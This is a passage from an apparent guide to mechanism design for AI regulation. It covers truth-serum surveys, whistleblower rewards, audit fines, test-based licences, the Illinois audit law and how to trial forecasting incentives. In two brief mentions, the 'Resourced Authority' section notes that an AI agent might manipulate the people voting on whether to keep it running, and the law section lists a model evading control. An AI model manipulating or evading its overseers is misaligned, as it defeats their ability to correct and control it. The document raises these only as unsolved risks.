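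The US government charged nuclear plant operators for similar cover according to a plant's maximum power output, so the fees gave them no reason to make a plant of a given size safer. Trout wants AI developers' fees to reflect risk. A government agency would estimate the cost of each type of disaster, and a yearly survey of independent experts and developers would estimate its probability. A developer would have to answer the latest survey before training a new model. Respondents would be paid using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Trout argues that this would cost less than relying on government inspections, and would let developers reveal how large a risk is without revealing the secrets behind their estimate.

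Trout recognises that developers would want to report low numbers. Suppose a developer's fee is $1 trillion times the mean risk estimate from 100 respondents, including the developer. If the developer lowers its estimate by one percentage point, the mean falls by 0.01 points and its fee falls by $100 million.

Trout's first remedy is to greatly increase the truth-serum payments. In the earlier safety-case example, lying lowered a reviewer's expected score by about 0.34 points. For that loss to outweigh a $100 million gain from lying, each point would have to be worth about $300 million. An honest reviewer who wrongly found a sound case inadequate would then lose more than $200 million, which no academic could pay. The government could apply the higher stakes only to developers, but it would still have to scale them to the most a developer might gain by lying.

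It could instead leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. The developer then can't lower its own fee by understating the risk, but it can raise its rivals' fees by overstating it. Raising its answer by one point adds about $101 million to the fee of every other developer. If it has four rivals and gains five cents for each dollar they lose, exaggerating by a point is worth about $20 million to it. Trout presents this rivalry as an advantage because it discourages developers from agreeing to report low numbers, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate the risk.

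Leaving out the developer's answer also removes the knowledge the survey is meant to collect. If the survey asks about each company's models separately, the people who know most about a company's failures have no influence on its fee. If it asks about any model trained with a given amount of computing power, as in Trout's sample question, careful and careless developers pay the same rate, which was also the weakness of the nuclear fees.

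Trout also wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts, so that everyone can expect most answers to be honest. This limits how much dishonest developers can shift the mean. If five developers each understate the risk by ten points, they lower the mean by 0.5 points in a group of 100 and by only 0.05 points in a group of 1,000. But honest developers have just as little influence. Suppose five developers have evidence of an 8% risk and answer 8%, while 95 outsiders who haven't seen it answer 2%. The mean is 2.3%. The truth serum may also fail to reward the developers for their better information. If respondents predicted that 10% of the group would answer 8%, but only 5% do, each developer gets an information score of ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.69.

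Developers could still collude. With their own answers left out, five developers who each agree to underreport the risk by one point save $404 million apiece. If the government has a 10% chance of catching them, each fine has to exceed $4 billion to deter them. Trout suggests modest rewards for whistleblowers, and if these raised the chance of detection to 50%, a fine of just over $800 million would be enough. But developers who know one another's interests could all report low numbers without discussing it, leaving little for a whistleblower to reveal.

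Trout would also bar participants from polling experts shortly before the government's survey, because the truth serum relies on people using their own evidence to predict others' answers. But outside organisations already publish frequent surveys of AI experts, and anyone could copy those results. Trout acknowledges that the truth serum needs more testing. The small online experiments that support it gave participants a far smaller incentive to lie than $100 million.

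### Paying whistleblowers instead

A whistleblower reward pays for evidence that someone can check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Suppose a law required AI developers to report near misses and fined them $50 million for hiding one. On the same terms, an engineer who exposed a hidden near miss would receive between $5 million and $15 million. Even if she had a one in ten chance of succeeding, her expected reward would be at least $500,000, compared with $1,400 from the prediction market. The regulator wouldn't need to know exactly how many shares she holds, or assume that she and other experts share a prior.

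The reward encourages her to report only some of what she knows. If hiding a near miss is legal, there is no fine to share. She also earns nothing for reporting that a model is safer than people think, or for a well-founded suspicion that she can't document. A reward based on the size of the fine may also tempt her to wait while the violation grows. The law also has to deny rewards to people who planned the violation, for the same reason that a sponsor wants principal-aligned payments.

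A whistleblower's report also doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. The regulator can give the evidence to a panel of forecasters who are scored on accuracy and have no stake in the company, and ask them for an updated probability.

Rewards could also make the answers to a survey like Trout's more honest. Nobody can observe the true probability of an AI disaster, but a company's own estimate may appear in its internal documents. The government could require each developer to report that estimate and reward employees who prove that the company privately used a higher one. If understating the risk by one percentage point saves a company $100 million and there is a 20% chance that an employee exposes it, a fine above $500 million would remove the expected gain. Companies might stop writing their estimates down, so the law would also have to require records of how they assess risk.

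## Designing licences, audits and penalties for AI developers

Paying for honest reports helps a regulator find out how dangerous a model is. To make the model safer, the regulator also has to change what the developer does. It can audit developers and fine the careless ones, or sell licences that are worth buying only if the developer has been careful.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a developer can save $50 million by skipping safety work that the law requires. Auditors catch a developer that cuts corners 20% of the time, and wrongly accuse a careful one 2% of the time. If the fine is F, cutting corners raises the developer's expected fine from 0.02F to 0.20F. Careful work is therefore the cheaper choice only if

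(0.20 − 0.02)F > $50 million,

which requires a fine of about $278 million. A careful developer then expects to lose 0.02 × $278 million, or $5.6 million, to false accusations. If careful work would otherwise earn it less than that, it will leave the market, so the participation constraint limits how large the fine can be.

Let G be the gain from cutting corners, d the chance of catching a careless developer, and f the chance of wrongly accusing a careful one. The smallest fine that deters cutting corners is G/(d − f), and a careful developer pays G/(d/f − 1) on average.

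| Audit | Careless caught | Careful accused | Fine needed | Expected cost to a careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 2% | $278 million | $5.6 million |
| Better detection | 40% | 2% | $132 million | $2.6 million |
| Fewer false accusations | 20% | 1% | $263 million | $2.6 million |
| Two independent audits must both accuse | 4% | 0.04% | $1,263 million | $0.5 million |

Better detection helps with both deterrence and participation, because the regulator can deter with a smaller fine and careful developers lose less when fined by mistake. Requiring two audits to agree protects careful developers best, but deterrence then takes a fine that few companies could pay.

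If a fine deters every developer from being careless, every developer the auditors accuse is innocent. The regulator knows this and will be tempted to waive the fine, but if developers expect a waiver, they have no reason to be careful.

### When fines stop working

A company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer has $100 million, raising the fine above that amount adds no deterrence. With the original audit, the expected penalty for carelessness is only 0.18 × $100 million = $18 million. To deter the developer, auditors would have to catch carelessness 52% of the time.

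*Limited liability* matters even more for disasters. Suppose a $60 million safety measure would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $100 million to society. But a developer with $20 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure would reduce its expected damages by only $20 million, and the developer won't buy it.

Lawyers call a company that can't pay what it owes *judgment-proof*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether developers of the most capable models will be judgment-proof and whether their industry is too big to fail. If a developer expects the government to rescue it, even a fine it could afford deters it less.

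The regulator can collect the money in advance as a deposit. If a $278 million deposit earns four percentage points less than the developer's other investments, it costs the developer $11 million a year, twice what it expects to lose to false accusations. The regulator could instead threaten to withdraw permission to operate, which would cost a profitable company its future earnings without requiring a deposit. That threat is less believable once hospitals and banks depend on the company's model. For losses too large for any company to pay, one option is government insurance with fees based on risk, as Trout proposes.

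### Letting developers sort themselves

A developer often knows more than the regulator about how careful it has been. *Screening* means offering a menu of contracts designed so that each type of developer prefers a different one.

Suppose careful developers' models have a 2% chance of showing a serious flaw in their first year on the market, and careless developers' models have a 20% chance. The regulator offers two routes to release:

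- The developer waits six months for government tests, which costs it $30 million in lost sales.
- It releases the model at once and pays $200 million if a serious flaw appears within a year.

A careful developer expects to pay $4 million if it releases at once, so it does, while a careless one expects to pay $40 million and chooses the tests instead. The regulator can then spend its testing budget on the models that need it, without asking developers how careful they are.

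Any payment between $150 million and $1.5 billion would separate the two types. If careless developers' models had only a 3% chance of a flaw, the range would shrink to between $1 billion and $1.5 billion, and a regulator with rough estimates could easily miss it. Limited liability can also prevent separation. A careless developer with only $100 million expects to lose at most $20 million by releasing at once, so it would pose as a careful one. The menu also wouldn't help if developers don't know how risky their own models are.

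### Licences that pay according to test results

The licences that Singh and colleagues propose work like a menu of bets. A company pays a fee in advance to enter the market and picks a licence, which caps its earnings based on how its system performs in tests. The fee is all the company can lose, so the regulator doesn't have to collect a fine from a company that can't pay.

In the simplest version, the fee is $15 million and the licence is worth $100 million if the system passes a test and nothing if it fails. A company will therefore apply only if its chance of passing is above 15%, even if its system doesn't meet the regulator's requirement and could pass only by luck. In a simulation with the same ratio of fee to market size, Singh and colleagues found that a laxer test drew in all the companies that should have stayed out. With a very strict test, even good systems passed less than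 15% of the time, so no companies applied.

How strict a test should be therefore depends on how much money is at stake. Scientists often accept a 5% chance of a false positive. If a licence is worth $1 billion, a test with that error rate would give a company with a bad system an expected return of $50 million for a $15 million fee.

A regulator that sees results one at a time can let the company bet its fee on them. Suppose the requirement is over 90% accuracy, and each correct answer multiplies the licence's value by 1.05 while each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.55. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the average multiplier is

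0.90 × 1.05 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 1,

so the company can't expect to gain. If the system gets 95 of the first 100 answers right, the licence grows from $15 million to about $78 million. The regulator caps the value at the size of the market, and the company can choose smaller or larger stakes.

### Which requirements a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues' goal is for every company that meets the requirement to expect a profit and for every other company to expect none. They prove that licences can achieve this if and only if the set of failing evidence distributions is closed and convex, which statisticians call a *credal set*. (An evidence distribution gives the probability of each test result a system might produce.)

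A set is convex if every mixture of two of its members is also a member. Suppose the requirement is over 90% accuracy for each of two groups of patients. One model scores 96% for the first group and 86% for the second, and another scores 86% and 96%. Both fail. But a company that sends each request to one of the two models at random scores 91% for both groups and passes, without improving either model.

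This defeats the licences. Suppose that neither failing model can earn more than the $15 million fee on average. If a licence depends on a single test answer, its average value for the mixture is halfway between its average values for the two models, so the mixture can't earn more than the fee either. An honest single model that scores 91% for both groups can't earn more than the fee either, because its answers have the same distribution as the mixture's. The regulator therefore has to let in a model that fails or keep out one that passes.

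A set is closed if it includes its own boundary. The set of models that fail a requirement of "over 90%" accuracy is closed because it includes models with exactly 90%, which a requirement of "at least 90%" would pass. If every model with less than 90% accuracy earns no more than the fee, a model with exactly 90% can't earn more either, since a licence's average value doesn't jump as accuracy changes.

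When the failing set is convex, for each passing system there is a weighted sum of test results that is higher on average for that system than for any failing one. The regulator can scale that sum into a licence whose highest average value for any failing system equals the fee.

The theorem is a problem for checklists because the set of systems that fail a checklist is usually not convex. A system fails if it fails any item, so the failing set is the union of the failing sets for each item, which is usually not convex even if each of those sets is. Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can refuse every mixture of failing systems as well as the failing systems themselves, but this excludes the honest 91% model. Or it can replace the checklist with a weighted average, but with equal weights the 96/86 model would average 91% and pass, even though it serves the second group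 badly.

Collecting more evidence reduces the problem. Suppose the regulator tests 10,000 independent cases from each group and pays out $100 million only if both scores exceed 90.4%. A model with 90% accuracy or less for either group then passes at most 9% of the time, while one with 91% for both passes about 96% of the time. Of the models that exceed 90% for both groups, only those barely above it would stay out. The company that switches between two models still gets in, but as long as it keeps switching, patients in both groups get correct answers 91% of the time. The regulator has to decide whether its rule applies to the service as a whole or to each model behind it.

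### How the licences did in experiments

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated regulator prohibited three specific distributions of results, and a company mixed all three equally. The company received a valuable licence when the regulator compared its results with each prohibited distribution separately, but not when the regulator also prohibited mixtures of them.

The second used photographs of land birds and waterbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model learned to rely partly on the background. Another model's training reduced this reliance. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, that model's licence reached the cap, while the ordinary model never recovered its fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator had defined the failing set by mixing an ordinary model's results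 with random guesses, so it knew in advance what bad behaviour looked like, whereas real regulators will often be looking for dangers they haven't seen.

In the third, companies had to keep the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions below 60 percentage points. The regulator used a measure that overstated the gap, which kept violators out. But a company with a permissible gap of 50 points might also stay out, because companies took part only when their gap was about 45 points or less.

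These guarantees assume that companies are rational and care only about average profit. The licences don't physically prevent anyone from releasing a model. An overconfident company may enter with a bad system, a cautious one may stay out despite having a good one, and companies may coordinate. Singh and colleagues also warn that fees and the cost of proving compliance could favour large incumbents.

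### What no scheme can achieve

Some limits apply to any rules that a regulator or a group of states could design. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a group chooses among three or more options, any of which could win, and members may rank them in any order, the only voting rule that always makes honesty best is one that lets a single member decide. Suppose nine states vote on AI rules, and the option with the most votes wins. Four states want voluntary standards, three want audits, and two want licences but prefer audits to voluntary standards. If everyone votes honestly, voluntary standards win. The two states that want licences do better by voting for audits, which then win by five votes to four.

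States can avoid this by adopting the median proposal if they are choosing a single number, such as how much computing power should trigger an audit, and each prefers results closer to its own ideal. A state whose ideal is below the median could move the median only by proposing a number above it, which would push the result further from that ideal.

Payments also avoid Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result, but they have limits. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if honesty is to be best whatever others do, and the group is always to make the most valuable choice, the payments have to follow the Groves pattern and can't always balance. This is why the shared incident database left $40,000 of its cost uncovered. An outside sponsor could pay that, but if all the major AI powers join a treaty to fund an inspection agency, there may be no outsider to cover the shortfall. They then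 have to accept that members may misstate what inspections are worth to them, or that the group will sometimes make the wrong choice.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem applies to bargains between two parties, such as one state paying another to pause a large AI project. Suppose the cost of the pause to the pausing state and its value to the paying state each lie between zero and $100 billion. Each state knows only its own figure and considers every value of the other's equally likely. The theorem implies that no voluntary bargaining procedure without outside money can complete every deal that would benefit both. Under the best procedure, they make a deal only if the pause is worth at least $25 billion more to the paying state than it costs the pausing state. That happens 28% of the time, although a deal would benefit both 50% of the time.

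Verification can help more than a better negotiating procedure. If inspectors establish that the pause costs the first state less than $40 billion and is worth more than $50 billion to the second, both states gain if the second pays the first $45 billion for the pause, whatever the exact figures.

### Other formal proposals

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models AI developers and the companies that build products on their models. Those companies want safer models because they bear some of the cost of safety failures, and competition among them generally increases investment in safety. In the model, audits and fines raise that investment at no extra cost to the government, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but they need funding. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement. With perfect audits, the fine in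 the earlier example would fall from $278 million to just over $50 million, and careful developers would never pay it.

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety as well as performance. The paper warns that weak regulation can backfire, for example if a developer spends less on safety once the law makes its customers responsible for safety.

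In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose giving the people affected by an AI agent control over its computing power. In each period, people contribute money either to keep the agent running or to stop it. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. If five supporters give 4 each and one objector gives 36, the supporters win by 100 to 36 despite giving less money. Specialised chips would run the agent only up to the amount of computing the group has authorised, and never above a ceiling set by outside safety tests.

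The formula requires reliable identity checks, because the objector could otherwise split 36 among nine false accounts and score 324. Chandra and colleagues assume these checks are already in place. The main problem they leave unsolved is that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it. They also exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for it, so the scheme couldn't replace audits aimed at a billion-dollar incident.

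### What an actual audit law requires

Most recent AI laws, including California's, New York's and parts of the EU's, rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But in July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports.

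From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk uses the same damage threshold as the running example, which is more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. But it covers fewer causes. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. An attack on hospitals by criminals who used a model to write the software for it would probably not count.

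The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as how it identifies dangerous capabilities. The developer sets its own thresholds, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Auditors can see all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, but the law neither requires them to test the model themselves nor makes release depend on passing the audit. A forecaster estimating the effect of compulsory outside audits, as defined earlier, should therefore not count the Illinois law as one.

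To protect auditors' independence, the law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can switch the next year, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The law also sets no minimum detection rate or maximum rate of false accusations, the two figures that determined the fine in the audit example. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that no national standards or certifications existed for such judgements, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work.

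Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties, which CBS News puts at up to $3 million per violation. Even if auditors caught every careless developer, one fine would not cancel a $50 million gain. With the original detection rates, the state would have to fine a developer for about 93 separate violations to reach $278 million. For companies this large, the cap on fines limits deterrence long before limited liability does.

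Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from publicity. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. If a bad report cost the developer $275 million in lost contracts, that loss and a single $3 million fine would be enough to make careful work worthwhile. But the developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the published copy, so customers may not learn how serious a failure was.

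## Testing a mechanism before relying on it

A sponsor who pays for forecasts of a rare disaster should test the mechanism first, because they may never learn that it failed. A legislature, by contrast, can amend a flawed audit law after a few years of experience. The sponsor should start with the cheapest tests, which are comparing the proof's assumptions with the setting and then simulating participants who try to cheat. A laboratory experiment and a field trial on questions that resolve soon can follow.

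### Checking the proof's assumptions

A few conversations with likely participants can show that a proof doesn't apply to them.

| Assumption | Mechanisms that need it | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts from the same probability | Peer prediction, Bayesian Truth Serum, self-resolving markets | Ask people for a probability before they read any evidence |
| People care only about their average payment | Scores paid in cash, market scoring rules | Offer a choice between $45 and a coin toss for $100 |
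| Money is worth the same whether or not the event happens | All ordinary scoring rules, including those that pay in lottery tickets | Ask about shares, jobs and insurance |
| Questions are independent | I-ELF, correlated agreement | See whether forecasters' past errors rise and fall together |

If people's starting probabilities for the billion-dollar incident range from 1% to 40%, the sponsor can rule out the truth serum without an experiment. If an engineer would lose her savings in an AI disaster, a prize is worth more to her after the disaster than if it never happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives a method for finding out in which outcome a participant values extra money more, and so whether she has a reason to misreport.

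Some proofs also assume that participants already know the information a mechanism is meant to elicit. Camara and colleagues show that when consumers would have to work to find out what a new product is worth to them, a standard method of eliciting what they would pay can produce a worse estimate than their shared prior. They propose first paying participants for predicting the average answer, which gives them a reason to investigate.

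### Letting simulated participants cheat

Suppose a sponsor plans to pay $1,000 to every forecaster whose Brier score is at least as good as the panel's median. The sponsor can test this rule by writing a program that gives each simulated forecaster a belief, tries every possible report for her, and switches her to the one that pays best.

Suppose the panel's estimates of the incident's probability range from 8% to 12%, with a median of 10%. A forecaster who believes 11% and reports it is paid only if the incident happens, which she expects 11% of the time. If she reports 9%, she is paid if it doesn't happen, which she expects 89% of the time. The program moves her report below the median, then does the same for everyone else above it. The median falls, and the process repeats until the whole panel reports 0%. Everyone then ties, so the sponsor pays all of them and learns nothing from their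 forecasts.

The program can find only the tricks its author lets it try, so the author should include waiting, copying, opening a second account and making a deal with another forecaster. Simulated forecasters also understand the payment rule perfectly, and real ones may not.

### An honest rule that made people less honest

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give people a probability and see whether they report it. The lottery-ticket payment described earlier, which economists call the *binarized scoring rule*, seemed safe for such experiments because in theory it rewards honest reporting whatever people's attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly under it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

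Researchers showed University of Pittsburgh undergraduates a red urn and a blue urn and told them the chance that the red one would be selected, such as 3 in 10. They then asked how likely it was that the selected urn was red, so the students only had to repeat the number. Each student did this in ten rounds, with $8 prizes at stake. The researchers told all the students that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning. They divided the students into groups of about 60, which differed in what else they learned about the payment.

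| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | Reports that moved towards 50% when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance of winning for each guess | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined the chances | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A short description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
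| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who saw their exact chances of winning gave false reports almost twice as often as those who knew only that honesty was best (p < 0.001). Another group started without the numbers but saw their chance of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

Students lose little by misreporting. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, or 84% overall. If she reports 70%, her chances are 91%, 51% and 83%. She gives up one percentage point overall, worth 8 cents, and gets a much better chance of winning if the urn is blue, the outcome she was worried about. One student wrote about staying at 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Students' attitudes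 to risk did not predict who misreported.

When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and just asked people to choose among the pairs of winning chances, a large majority still did not choose the best pair.

This bias is especially worrying for rare events. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 11% also lowers her overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, while her chance of winning if the event happens rises from 2% to 21%. The experiment did not test probabilities that low, but the pull towards 50% was stronger at 20% and 80% than at 30% and 70%.

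The bias can also hide real disagreement. Danz and colleagues repeated a study of how confident men and women are of winning a contest. When participants saw no numbers on the payment, men rated their chance of winning 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well rated theirs. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. For the same reason, a panel of worried and sceptical AI experts could seem closer to agreement than it is.

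### What later studies found

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Reanalysis rules out some errors of analysis but doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment that asked for predictions about the UK National Lottery. He planned to recruit 140 people at a conference but got 8.

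Healy and Kagel present the most substantial challenge in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. Their participants at Ohio State University answered some questions alone and others in pairs, and the researchers read each pair's chat for signs that they were gaming the payment. When given full details of the lottery-ticket payment, 97% of individuals correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing a red marble, and 85% correctly reported a 50% chance for a coin flip. At least once, 8 of the 61 pairs under that payment submitted an answer that differed from the belief they had stated in the chat. On hard questions, most errors came from confusion.

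Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the Pittsburgh experiment, with about 100 US adults in each of five groups. They call it a "robust replication", not an exact one. The online participants typed a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked a slider above payment figures that changed as they moved it. Healy and Kagel conclude that the results are sensitive to screen design. The design may therefore matter as much as the payment rule.

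Researchers at Ohio State also tested a lottery version of the formula that pays in proportion to the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under that formula, someone who believes an event is 60% likely does best by reporting 100%, yet 90% of individuals reported 60%. People with no strong reason to lie are often honest even when lying pays, so honest reports in a laboratory are weak evidence that a payment rule works. A sponsor should test a rule that rewards lying alongside the one it wants to use. It should also offer some participants a side payment for a low group forecast, to imitate on a small scale the incentive an engineer has from owning shares.

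Other evidence is mixed. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, support an earlier finding that lottery tickets work better than a Brier score paid in cash. But in an online experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reported in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people paid in lottery tickets made larger errors than people with no incentive for accuracy. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson review many such experiments and conclude that the most popular payment rules discourage honesty.

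### How to describe the payment

The sponsor should tell participants that an honest answer gives them the best expected reward, explain the rule briefly in the instructions, and keep payment figures off the page where they answer. It should also give the full formula to anyone who asks. In the Pittsburgh group that saw no details, one student in 60 asked. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding incentives completely, and their short description worked almost as well as giving no details. Healy and Kagel, despite their different results, also recommend explaining the rule only in the instructions.

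The statement about honesty has to be true. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) points out that researchers can honestly make such a statement only if some payment rule makes it true for the question being asked. A sponsor who awards a prize for the top score can't make it, and one who uses peer prediction has to add "if the others are honest too".

A payment that is easy to explain also helps. Lehmann's review blames complexity for much of the weak evidence on peer prediction, since a reward can't motivate people who don't understand how to earn it. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, favours a list of simple choices. For the billion-dollar question, each row could ask which of these a forecaster prefers:

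- $1,000 in 2031 if there has been no incident
- $1,000 in 2031 with a fixed chance, such as 90%, in a public draw

The fixed chance rises from row to row, and the sponsor pays out on one row chosen at random. A forecaster who believes an incident has a 10% chance should prefer the first prize until the fixed chance exceeds 90%. She doesn't have to combine two layers of chance, because a lie gives her the worse prize on some rows. The sponsor can put most of the rows between 95% and 100% if it cares about rare events. Neither prize requires an incident, so nobody gains by causing one.

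Even this may confuse people. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) tested a closely related rule and found that participants made more false reports when they were told about the incentives, because they misunderstood them.

### Running a field trial

A field trial should use the kind of people the sponsor will eventually rely on, and questions that resolve within months. For AI risk, these might ask whether auditors will find a serious flaw in a named model, or how many incidents above $10 million insurers will report. The sponsor should assign people at random to three groups:

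- one that receives a flat fee, with no reward for accuracy
- one that answers a simple poll and receives a Brier or log score
- one that uses the new mechanism

The flat-fee group shows whether incentives help at all, as the control group did in the reciprocal-scoring experiment. The poll shows whether the new mechanism is worth its complexity. *Prediction markets* (Healy and colleagues, 2010) found in laboratory experiments that a poll repeated over several rounds beat a standard market when information was complex and traders were few, as is the case for many AI questions.

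The poll and the mechanism should cost the same, and the sponsor should decide in advance how it will combine and score the forecasts. If the mechanism is a market, the trial should use several small markets, because one stubborn trader could decide the result if there were only one. The sponsor should also let some forecasts determine a real decision, such as which developer the auditors visit first. Otherwise nobody has a reason to manipulate the forecasts, and the trial can't test how well the mechanism resists manipulation, which is one of the main dangers.

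### How many questions a trial needs

Suppose the mechanism lowers the average Brier penalty by 0.01 compared with the poll. That is a large improvement, equal to removing a ten-point error from every forecast. But luck makes the difference between the two vary from question to question, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% *power*), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the sponsor needs

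n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 1,760 questions.

At 20 questions a month, that takes more than seven years. An improvement of 0.03 would need only about 200 questions. Recruiting more forecasters helps less than it might seem, because it doesn't remove the luck in the outcomes.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If the differences within each monthly batch of 20 have a correlation of just 0.1, perhaps because they all depend on the pace of AI progress, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 5,100.

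Forecasts of rare events are even harder to test. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them happens. A mechanism that always gave 0.1% would then score better than one that correctly gave 1%, under both the Brier and the log score. The sponsor would need about 300 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, and about 2,100 for an 80% chance of showing that 1% was the better forecast under the log score.

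No realistic field trial can therefore show that a mechanism improves forecasts of catastrophe. A sponsor could show that it improves forecasts of common events, and separately that people report small probabilities accurately when the experimenter knows the right answer. Lottery draws suit the second test because the experimenter can compare each report with the true probability without waiting for a rare win. Lehmann's review also cites a 2025 study of low-probability events by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues. Scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts made their reports more accurate than offering no incentive, and worked about as well as the Brier score. Applying these results to the billion-dollar question still requires assuming that people treat an AI disaster much as they treat the events in the tests.

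### Signs of failure

Some problems show up in the pattern of reports long before the questions resolve.

| Sign | What it suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reports bunch at 5%, 10% or 50% | Little research, hedging, or a scale too coarse for rare events | Ask for odds such as 1 in 300, and see whether a larger reward changes the pattern |
| Reports follow the expected consensus | The payment rewards agreement more than evidence | Ask privately for each person's own belief and her guess of the median |
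| Most trading comes just before the close | Traders are waiting for others to reveal what they know | Compare with the dates of public news, or close some markets at random times |
| Forecasts become extreme near the end of a contest | People just below the prize cut-off are gambling | Compare them with people who are safely above it or far below it |
| The best-informed people leave | The fee is too low, or taking part puts their jobs at risk | Compare the early accuracy of those who left and those who stayed, and ask why they left |

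None of these signs is conclusive. A forecaster who says 10% may not be able to tell 10% from 11%. Answers of exactly 50% are more suspicious when the evidence points elsewhere. In the Pittsburgh experiment, students also had to update their guesses after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the right answer was well away from 50%, those who had seen the payment figures answered exactly 50% four times as often as those who hadn't (11.6% against 2.9%). But people may favour the middle for reasons other than money. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2019), in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation*, told participants that a computer's bid was equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, but most still reported that bids inside the range were more likely than those at its ends.

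When forecasters leave, a bad mechanism can also look good. Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters have an average Brier penalty of 0.15 and the other 20 have one of 0.25. If those 20 find the mechanism tedious and leave, the average falls from 0.17 to 0.15, although nobody is forecasting better. That drop is twice the improvement the 1,760 questions were meant to detect. The sponsor should keep collecting a few plain forecasts from people who leave, for a flat fee, and compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who left.

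## What to study, and in what order

Someone who wants to design and test these schemes needs parts of economics, computer science, statistics and law that few degree programmes combine. As an example of the workload, the University of Copenhagen's master's course *Mechanism Design* takes 206 hours over one term, only 42 of them in lectures. The exercises below come with answers so people studying alone can check their work.

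### Foundations

Nearly everything in the field relies on probability and Bayesian statistics. A student should be able to calculate conditional expectations, update on evidence that may overlap, and describe how averages behave in large samples. *Introduction to Probability*, by Joseph Blitzstein and Jessica Hwang, covers most of this and is free online. *How To Predict The Future* (Ornstein, 2025) is a gentler course that starts with the fundamentals of probability and reaches Brier scores within a week and prediction markets within a month.

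*Exercise.* Two forecasters each moved from 10% to 25% after hearing of a near miss, as in the earlier example. There is an even chance that they heard of the same one. What should the combined forecast be? (About 31%. It is not halfway between 25% and 50%, because it is likelier that both heard something if there was only one thing to hear.)

Convex analysis is the mathematics behind scoring rules, automated market makers and the licences of Singh and colleagues. Chapters 2, 3 and 5 of Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* are enough for most papers, and the book is also free. Someone who only wants to use scoring rules needs only the tangent-line picture.

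*Exercise.* Singh and colleagues prove that licences can enforce every possible threshold on a measure only if the measure is *quasi-convex*, meaning that a mixture of two systems never scores higher than the better of the two. Which of these qualify: average accuracy across two groups of patients, accuracy for the worse-served group, or accuracy for the better-served group? (The first and third. The second fails because two models that each score 86% for their worse group can score 91% when mixed.)

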